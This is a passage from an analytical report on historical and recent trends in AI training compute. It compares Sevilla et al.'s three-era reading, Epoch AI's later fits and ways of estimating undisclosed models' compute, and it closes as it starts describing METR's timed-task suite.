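The simplest alternative to a third era is a single trend line through every system from AlexNet to February 2022. Its doubling time is 5.7 months, with an interval from 4.9 to 6.8, and leaving out the large-scale models still gives 5.7 months. The largest models can therefore be read as the upper edge of a wide scatter, and estimating the field's growth rate over the whole period doesn't require treating them as a separate group.

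Removing the large models raises the R² from 0.60 to 0.69, but this is weak evidence that they form a separate group. Removing the highest points from a scatter plot usually improves the fit to the rest, whether or not the removed points come from a different population.

The choice between the single-trend and three-era readings matters more for forecasts of the largest models. Their training compute should grow about 4.3-fold a year under the single-trend reading, the same rate as for other models, and about 2.2-fold a year under the three-era reading. After five years, the forecasts differ by a factor of about 26.

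### Why OpenAI's rate was faster

Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months. They wrote that many analyses based on OpenAI's estimate had therefore been biased towards rapid developments, by about a factor of two.

To find the cause, they divided their own data at the release of AlphaZero in December 2017, the end of OpenAI's period.

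| Period | Models | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 months | 3.2–7.8 |
| September 2015 to December 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 months | 2.1–3.5 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3–7.1 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 months | 3.1–6.0 |
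| December 2017 to February 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 months | 5.4–14.6 |

Most of the difference between OpenAI's growth rate and the database's comes from the time period. OpenAI's rate is 3.5 doublings a year, while the database's is 3.2 for the same years and 2.1 for the period up to 2022. Using a different set of systems therefore accounts for about a fifth of the difference, and extending the period accounts for the rest. The effect of the different systems could easily be chance, since OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months lies well inside the interval for the 31 systems.

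This comparison shows that OpenAI's particular choice of about fifteen results mattered little. Because both samples consist of well-known systems, it does not show whether a random sample of AI research would have looked different.

Sevilla and colleagues saw two ways to interpret the table. Either all models follow a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017, or OpenAI had mixed two groups of models. They preferred the second interpretation. The seven large models all appeared in the last 28 months of the period OpenAI studied, which made its trend line steeper. Without them, compute doubled every 4.5 months up to the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, with no sign of a slowdown.

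They argued that either the choice of time window or the separation of large models is enough to explain the gap with OpenAI. The case for separation is weaker. Removing the large models from OpenAI's period lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5, less than half of the way to the long-run figure of 5.7. The interval for the regular models, 3.2 to 7.8 months, includes 5.7, so separation could explain the whole gap, but on the central estimates it explains only part.

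As with the full set of models, the training compute of regular models grew faster in each of the shorter periods than over the whole, because the later trend line starts below the end of the earlier one, here by a factor of five. Typical training compute is unlikely to have fallen fivefold overnight. More probably, noise or a change in which systems entered the database tilted at least one of the shorter lines. A fit that forced the lines to meet would better test whether growth changed in 2017.

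The team preferred separate trends because of the supposed change in funding and because the large-scale trend fitted events after 2017 better than OpenAI's line did. For the second point, they relied on Lyzhov's evidence that growth in the largest runs had stalled. Lyzhov estimated in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) that staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

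The stall is evidence against OpenAI's rate, but it is much weaker evidence on whether large models form a separate group. A single trend that doubles about every six months, with a few runs far above it in 2017, would also produce a pause in new records.

### A tentative division

Sevilla and colleagues were less certain of the three-era division than of the new growth rate. They called the division one of their "more speculative contributions" and wrote that a separate trend had "arguably" begun in 2015 or 2016. They acknowledged that the threshold for large-scale models was debatable, that noise might explain part of the pattern, and that only more data could settle the matter.

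In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 threshold with a simpler rule that counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest at its release. Its current database uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The 2022 large-scale line starts at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than thirty times lower, so the two uses cover different sets of models.

Other work has since adopted the 2015 boundary. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) started from 796 notable models and kept the 276 that had compute estimates and were published between October 2015, "the start of the large-scale ML era", and the end of 2023. The date is a reasonable starting point for a study of recent costs, but data filtered this way can't help test whether a new era began in 2015, because they contain no earlier models for comparison.

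## What larger compute databases have shown since 2024

The 2022 database covered only about six years of very large models, too few to settle whether they followed a separate trend. In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It described training compute as growing four- to fivefold a year, both for the largest models and for the field as a whole, and no longer treated large-scale models as a separate era. It also found that growth in the largest models' compute had slowed around 2018.

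### Growth rates for different groups

Frontier models here are those that were among the ten largest when they were released. Epoch AI applied a similar rule within each company. All the periods below end in May 2024.

| Models | Start of period | Growth per year | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× | 5.9 months |
| Notable models since the 2022 paper | February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× | 5.6 months |
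| Frontier models | 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models after the slowdown | about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× | 5.8 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's largest | August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2× | 5.0 months |
| Google DeepMind's largest | July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1× | 5.2 months |
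| Meta's largest | July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1× | 4.2 months |

Most of these are 90% intervals, although Epoch AI labels two of them 80% in one place and 90% in another. The groups overlap heavily. GPT-4, for example, counts as a notable model, a frontier model, a language model and an OpenAI model. Agreement between the rows is therefore weaker evidence for a common rate than agreement between nine separate datasets would be.

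The training compute of language models grew much faster than that of other models because language models started small. Growth among the ten largest language models slowed around June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021), when GPT-3 brought them level with the largest models of any kind.

As a check, Epoch AI projected training compute forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, at fixed growth rates. Growth of 4× to 5× a year gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10^25 by December 2023. Epoch estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which came out that March, and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out that December. The data behind the growth rates include both models, so this is not a true forecast. An analyst using only data from before GPT-3 would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Those rates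 put the largest model of December 2023 between 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

### What became of the large-scale era

Much of the slow growth that the 2022 paper found among large models came from its rule for choosing them. When Epoch AI applied the old threshold of 0.76 standard deviations to the new data, large models grew 3.7× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with an interval from 3.4× to 4.0×. The top-ten rule gave 5.3× a year for the same data and years. Epoch AI preferred the top-ten rule because outliers and small models affect it less.

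Later models are also evidence against a separate, slower trend. Google's language model PaLM came out in April 2022, just after the 2022 database closed, and used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the record had then doubled every 10.3 months, the rate of the large-scale era, it would have reached 3.5 × 10^25 by July 2025. At 4.3× a year, the single-trend rate, it would have reached 2.9 × 10^26. Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10^26, 14 times the first figure and less than twice the second. Even a 2022 Epoch AI projection that assumed continued six-month doubling was too low, as its range for the largest run of 2025 ended at 1.4 × 10^26.

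A few training runs far above the trend can make steady growth look as if it sped up and then slowed. Suppose the largest run of each year grows fivefold a year from 2013 to 2022, except that the 2017 run is ten times larger than the trend implies. A line fitted to the 2013–2017 runs shows growth of 7.9× a year, and one fitted to the 2017–2022 runs shows 3.6×. The underlying rate is constant, but the outlier raises the end of the first line and the start of the second.

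AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero had this effect on the real data. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counted about ten doublings in the compute of the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one in the following three years. Epoch AI left both programs out of its preferred fit, partly because they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data.

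The late-2015 boundary also depends on which models the database contains. In Epoch AI's current table, the record rises almost ninetyfold between June and December 2014, from 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP for an image classifier to 3.0 × 10^20 for a language model called SNM-skip. AlphaGo Fan, the Go program of October 2015, used only about a quarter more compute than SNM-skip, so an analyst looking for a jump in this table would place it in 2014. The 2017 burst is missing because the table's low figure for AlphaGo Zero is only a tenth of its figure for Google's 2016 translation system. Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not explain the low figure.

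### The slowdown around 2018

The slowdown in frontier models still appears without the AlphaGo programs, but its size depends on whether they are included and on whether the two fitted lines have to meet. The last column shows how much lower the BIC is for two lines than for one.

| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Lines at the break | Date of break | Interval for date | Growth afterwards | BIC improvement |
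|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Meet | January 2018 | December 2016 to January 2018 | 3.3× | 38 |
| Included | May jump | June 2018 | December 2016 to April 2019 | 4.4× | 44 |
| Excluded | Meet | January 2018 | October 2016 to August 2019 | 4.2× | 21 |
| Excluded | May jump | August 2018 | September 2014 to June 2020 | 4.8× | 19 |

Two lines fit better than one in every random resample, whichever version of the data Epoch AI used. This is strong evidence that growth among frontier models did not follow a single straight line, but the rate since 2018 is much less certain. Forecasts from the lowest and highest rates in the table differ by a factor of about six after five years. In the last row, the interval for later growth (3.8× to 6.0×) includes the single line's 5.3×, so part of the change could be a one-time shift in level rather than a change in growth rate.

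Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a slowdown using a different rule that kept models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. This rule is more sensitive to outliers than the top-ten rule, because a single extreme run raises the threshold for every model after it. Lohn also pointed to the widening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. A year earlier, Lohn and Musser had described OpenAI's fast trend as almost uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

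Epoch AI suggested that experiments before 2018 had been small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build. Epoch AI was not confident in this explanation.

### A possible speed-up among all notable models

None of the alternatives Epoch AI tried was reliably better than a single straight line for notable models of all sizes. In the best-fitting bent line, growth speeds up to 5.6× a year in December 2018, but the interval for that date runs from November 2013 to October 2023. The bent line scored 6.2 BIC points worse than the single line, although it won in 42% of resamples. A hyperbolic curve, which speeds up continuously, scored 2.7 points worse than the single line and won in 24%. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule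 out an acceleration.

The single line's lead over the bent line in BIC score depends on how many extra parameters the bent line is penalized for. The p-values that Epoch AI reports next to the BIC scores match a penalty for three, but a bend needs only two. With 333 models, each parameter adds 5.8 points to the penalty, so removing one shrinks the lead to 0.4, which is close to a tie. The right penalty for a break date found by searching the data is also disputed, so these data can't show whether growth was steady or sped up modestly.

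The same database therefore shows a slowdown under one inclusion rule and no clear change under the other. One reason is that the top-ten rule becomes stricter as the database grows. Epoch AI's current table starts in 2010, and all 18 of its models from 2010 to 2012 would rank among the ten largest listed up to their release, compared with only 15 of its 54 models from 2024. Including the larger models from before 2010 might remove a few of the 18, but the contrast would remain. Because the rule includes fairly ordinary models early on and only exceptional ones later, it makes early growth look faster than it was and may exaggerate the slowdown.

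Epoch AI tested other cut-offs, from the five largest models to the twenty largest, and found growth between 5.2× and 5.4× a year. Choosing ten therefore barely affects the estimate, but every cut-off relies on the same sparse early data.

Using all notable models avoids this problem but makes the trend depend on what counts as notable. The 2024 update used much the same criteria as the 2022 paper. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can now also qualify if it cost more to train than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Few models of AlexNet's time could qualify on cost, so the new criterion mostly adds recent models that used a lot of compute, which makes the trend steeper.

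Epoch AI's headline growth rate for training compute is 4.4× a year since 2010. Its latest regression gives 4.7×, up from 4.1× in 2024. The number of models rose by 95, from 333 to 428, but only 56 models in the current table came out after May 2024. The other 39 or so are net additions from earlier years. The higher rate could therefore reflect faster recent growth or a change in the older data. It could also be due to chance, since the intervals for the two estimates overlap.

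### When the fast trend began

None of these fits can date the start of fast growth, because they all begin in 2010. The larger database is also less helpful for earlier years. In June 2026, it contained 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. Epoch AI collected the older models mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search.

When two trend lines have to meet, the break is the date they cross. If compute doubled every 20 months before the break and grew 4.1× a year after it, the ratio of the later line to the earlier one grows 2.7× a year. Moving either line up or down by a factor of 2.7 therefore moves the break by a year.

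Suppose the lines cross at the start of 2010:

- Adding small old models that lower the whole earlier line by a factor of 2.7 moves the break back to the start of 2009.
- Adding large models throughout the later period, so that the whole later line rises by the same factor, also moves it to 2009.
- Adding large models only at the recent end makes the later line steeper. If its growth rate rises from 4.1× to 4.7× while its height in 2019 stays the same, its starting point in 2010 falls by a factor of 3.4 and the break moves to early 2011.

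Ordinary changes to a database can therefore account for the whole difference between a break in 2010 and one in 2012. They are unlikely to account for the speed-up itself, because doubling times of about 20 months and six months are so far apart. Epoch AI noted that the difference in growth before and after 2010 might also reflect a smooth acceleration over a longer period, in which case there is no exact break date.

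### The largest runs since 2024

More recent fits mostly show steady growth at the frontier. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The estimate uses the five largest models instead of ten. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, likewise treat compute growth as constant from 2019 to 2025.

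Small changes in the fitting procedure can still create a break. In January 2025, Epoch AI fitted trends to the training compute of 60 frontier language and multimodal models developed outside China since 2018. With a minimum of ten models on each side of a break, the preferred fit was a single line with growth of 4.8× a year. Lowering the minimum to five changed the preferred fit to one with a break in late 2019 and growth of 4.4× a year afterwards.

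Other methods give somewhat lower rates. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the record for training compute grew 3.9× a year. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied growth in spending, about 2.6× a year, by growth in computation per dollar, about 1.35×, and got 3.5× a year for compute. The same calculation with Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, 3.5× for training costs and 1.49× for chip performance per dollar, gives 5.2×. Most of the difference between these two results comes from their estimates of how fast spending on training has grown.

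Training compute has grown much more slowly for the best-performing models than for the largest ones. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which is growth of at most 1.6× a year. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

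Epoch AI attributed this to new methods for post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. With these methods, a model could reach the same performance using roughly a tenth of the initial training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies lacked the computing resources to expand every stage at once. Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. Post-training had typically used about a hundredth as much compute as the initial stage, but by one estimate it could grow tenfold every four months, which would close the gap in eight months.

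Evidence of a rebound in 2026 is indirect. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that their error in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. Larger runs could explain this, but so could better algorithms or data. In a forum comment, gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up initial training for two years and then caught up through several larger runs. The comment gives no compute figures, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which counts against a complete stall.

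Growth at 5× a year will also become harder to sustain. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023, so the largest runs need a rising share of new chips. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4× a year, and expects their length to reach an economic limit of around nine months by about 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

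The public data are too sparse to show whether a slowdown or a rebound has begun. The latest model in the table behind Epoch AI's 4.4× figure dates from September 2025. The table also omits GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI has only a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

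## Estimating the compute of models whose makers disclose little

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It gave high-precision estimates for nine of them, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and had rougher figures for another sixteen. It had no figure for the other eight, which all came from OpenAI or Google. Claims about how fast the largest training runs have grown since 2023 therefore rely heavily on indirect estimates, and a wrong assumption behind those estimates can change the apparent trend.

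### Counting parameters and tokens

The most reliable method needs only the size of a model and the amount of text in its training data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For these models, the factors of 2 and 3 in OpenAI's 2018 operation count combine into a single 6:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published both numbers for its DeepSeek-V3 model:

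6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimate uses active parameters because a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only a small part of its network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and using that count would make the estimate 18 times too high.

In *Estimation*, the guide to its database methods, Epoch AI prefers counting operations to working from hardware, because counting doesn't require a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. But most leading developers no longer publish the numbers needed for the count.

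### Chips, time and cost

Without a parameter count, researchers can use OpenAI's other 2018 method, which estimates compute from the chips used, the training time and an assumed utilisation. OpenAI wrote that its 2020 image model iGPT-L trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, or the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit number format, for which the V100's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second, and 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The number format can matter more than the utilisation. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the estimate.

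For GPT-4, even the chips and training time come from second-hand reports. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25, so the true figure could plausibly be two to two and a half times higher or lower. Yet Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" record, a label that allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. The labels are broad categories, so an individual estimate can be much more precise than its label suggests.

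A compute estimate can start from a stated training cost instead of the number of chips and the training time. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

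Each input is uncertain. If the phrase means $20 million to $50 million, a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3, and utilisation is 30% to 50%, the highest estimate is about eight times the lowest. Epoch AI's published range, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, is similarly wide.

Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, made a similar statement about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI cites his statement alongside its estimate that the model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but it derived that estimate from benchmark scores.

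### Working back from benchmark scores

Epoch AI also used benchmark scores to estimate GPT-4 Turbo's training compute, because it had too little information about the model's size, hardware or cost. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute was known. It then read off the compute at which each curve reached GPT-4 Turbo's score. The median across benchmarks was 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

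Epoch AI tested the method by withholding the known compute of some models and then estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, against a true value of 1.0 × 10^24. The method assumes that a model uses compute about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curves, so it overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models and underestimates that of inefficient ones.

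The estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute from its benchmark scores, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, seems to be much too low. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, even the low end of both ranges gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Middle values give about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the benchmark estimate.

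Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, because they use extra compute while answering, which raises their scores without additional training. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out after the models it had estimated this way. Training methods had improved by then, so the older curves would have given too high an estimate of the model's compute.

### How reinforcement learning changes the Grok 4 estimate

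In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The compute this takes is easy to calculate if the developer publishes enough detail. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts three steps for each token in the model's attempts: generating it, checking its probability under a reference copy of the model, and updating the model. The first two take about 2 FLOP per parameter each and the update takes about 6, for a total of about 10, compared with 6 in ordinary training.

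Suppose a developer gave a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 a million tasks, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt. That would use about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute as calculated above. Ten times as many tasks would raise the share to 18%.

The public information about Grok 4's training compute is a ratio. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the developer, xAI, said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The total therefore depends on how much compute Grok 3 used, for which the table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. We also assume that the initial training of both models used the same amount.

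| Grok 3's reinforcement learning, relative to its initial training | Implied total for Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1% | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 5% | 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10% | 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 20% | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 matches the 1% row. At 10%, Grok 4 would have used nearly twice as much compute as Grok 3, instead of about 9% more.

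An estimate based on chip time gives a different result. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, based on what it knows about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up. Epoch describes xAI's public statements as often vague. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, those hours amount to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning usually uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating text. If reinforcement learning took half the hours and ran at 10% utilisation, the total would fall to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

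A larger share of reinforcement learning raises the compute estimate if the initial training is held fixed, but lowers it if chip-hours are held fixed. The published figures for chip-hours and FLOP are also hard to reconcile. Unless xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run, reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would require 57% utilisation, above the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical.

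### From a wrong estimate to a wrong trend

Suppose the compute of the largest models doubles every 5.6 months for 48 months, or 8.57 times. If the estimate for the last model is three times too high or too low, that adds or removes 1.58 doublings. An analyst who uses only the first and last models would then find:

48 / (8.57 + 1.58) = 4.7 months

48 / (8.57 − 1.58) = 6.9 months

A factor of three is the error that Epoch AI allows for its "confident" records. The less certain labels give much wider ranges:

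| Label of the last model | Allowed error | Doubling time found |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 4.7 to 6.9 months |
| Likely | 10× | 4.0 to 9.1 months |
| Speculative | 31× | 3.5 to 13.3 months |

Growth estimates over short periods are more sensitive to such errors. Over 12 months, the same threefold error would give a doubling time anywhere from 3.2 to 21.5 months, so one uncertain model at the end of a one-year window can create an apparent break by itself.

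A regression through many models is steadier because each model has little influence on the slope. But it averages out only independent errors. The next table shows the doubling times a regression would give if models were evenly spaced over the 48 months and the true doubling time were 5.6 months.

| Threefold error in | 25 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| The last model only | 5.4 to 5.8 months | 5.5 to 5.7 months |
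| Every model, independently | 5.0 to 6.4 months | 5.3 to 6.0 months |
| All models in the second half, in the same direction | 4.4 to 7.6 months | 4.4 to 7.7 months |

The middle row gives 90% ranges, assuming that nine in ten errors are smaller than a factor of three. Quadrupling the number of models halves the effect of independent errors but doesn't reduce the effect of a shared one. A shared error that begins partway through the series also looks like a level shift, which can appear as a change in growth rate when two joined lines are fitted to the data.

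Estimates for different models are likely to share errors, because researchers often use the same assumption for many recent models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allowed for this when estimating the training costs of several Chinese models. In each of 50,000 simulations, they drew one value for utilisation and one for the price of a chip-hour and applied both to every model. The 2022 intervals of Sevilla and colleagues do not include shared errors.

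Benchmark-based estimates rely on the same fitted curves. If the compute needed for a given score fell to a third each year, estimates from an old curve would be three times the true value after one year and nine times after two. Compute growth would appear to speed up even if its rate had stayed constant.

### Missing models and circular estimates

Leaving out models with undisclosed compute avoids these errors but changes the sample. The nine models with high-precision estimates above 10^25 FLOP come from ByteDance, Zhipu, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and xAI. A trend based only on these models would describe companies that disclose more, and those companies may not follow the same strategy as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

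Leaving out models whose makers disclose little could bias estimates of compute growth in either direction. Growth would look slower than it was if the more secretive companies trained the largest models. But if those companies moved to smaller models with more reinforcement learning, the omission could hide a real slowdown.

Limited disclosure also makes forecasts of the number of large models hard to check. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated past growth to project around 30 such models by the start of 2027, but its count covers only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. A lower count could therefore result from slower growth or less disclosure.

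Inferring compute from benchmark scores keeps more models in the sample, but it makes the estimates partly circular. Scores contributed to nine of Epoch AI's 25 numerical estimates above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also used leaderboards to find candidates from lesser-known developers, so it could easily have missed a large but weak model.

If better training methods had made models improve faster in 2024 while compute kept growing at its old rate, compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores would have sped up too, and an analyst might conclude that larger training runs had caused the improvement. Epoch AI therefore advises excluding these estimates from studies of how compute affects benchmark scores, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out. It also makes sense to exclude them when comparing the dates of breaks in compute and capability.

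### What counts as training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the usual measure as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. It was fairly clear what to count when nearly all of that compute went into one initial run, but reinforcement learning makes it less clear. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately, and a distinct phase that starts from an already trained model can count as fine-tuning. Denain and Wu include both the initial training and everything after it in a final training run.

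Counting the later stages of training made little difference while those stages were small. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, from o1-preview to the December 2024 preview of o3, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training used 1% to 30% as much compute as the underlying model. If reinforcement learning grew to use as much compute as the initial training, including it would double the total. A doubling equals five or six months of growth at the usual rate, so a database that started counting reinforcement learning partway through would show an artificial jump.

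A similar question arises with synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training had not involved a larger or more expensive model, which avoids the problem in that case. Anthropic has said that MiniMax, a Chinese company, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Counting only MiniMax's own compute leaves out some of the compute its models depended on, but adding all of Claude's training compute would count it again for every company that copied Claude.

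Experiments and unreleased models use most of the research budget. Denain and Wu compared three developers, using stock-market filings for the two Chinese companies.

| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

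These shares are rough, and MiniMax's depends on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The figures are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Still, all three companies used most of their research compute for something other than the final runs behind their released models.

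For a long historical series, compute for the final model is the more practical measure, because older papers rarely report experiments. However, it is less useful for measuring how much compute is needed to make progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. The share used for research fell from about three quarters to half, but research compute would still have roughly tripled. Over part of the same period, OpenAI probably reduced the compute in its final training runs.

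### The largest models of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's estimates for five prominent models of 2025 differ widely in quality. The larger figure for GPT-4.5 is based on the middle of the estimated ranges for chip count and training time, and on about 39% utilisation.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |
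| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Estimated chips and training time |
| | | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Comparison with other models |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3 and an assumed scale-up |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6 × 10^25 FLOP (range 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Indirect estimate |

The ranges support Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If the errors are independent and GPT-4.5's compute is estimated from its hardware, the chance that GPT-4.5 used more is above 90%. The benchmark-based estimate for GPT-4.5 would make the two models almost equal in compute, but it is hard to reconcile with a cluster of at least 40,000 H100s running for three months.

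OpenAI also had reasons to train a smaller model. According to Epoch AI, applying the new post-training methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more time, data and experiments. OpenAI was also under pressure because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. These reasons are not direct evidence of GPT-5's size.

Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed roughly 10^27 FLOP for its initial training alone, according to Transformer. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 is only about three times its estimate for GPT-4. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI was adding chips.

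Public estimates for 2026 are scarcer. An Epoch AI summary that links to data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. Companies had the hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre could do about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took to train. Together, these would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4. The record may be unchanged because developers used their new capacity for experiments and for serving users, or because they trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their compute.

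## METR's timed-task experiments and the first sign of a 2024 speed-up

METR can measure a model's time horizon without knowing how its developer trained it or how much compute the training used. The results depend on which tasks METR chose and how long people took to complete them. In a March 2025 paper, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, and noticed that the newest models seemed to be improving faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of that paper, added OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and estimated a doubling time of 207 days.

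### Tasks and human times

The original suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources:

- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take people between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation.
- RE-Bench contributed seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each, such as repairing a language model with scrambled internal word representations.
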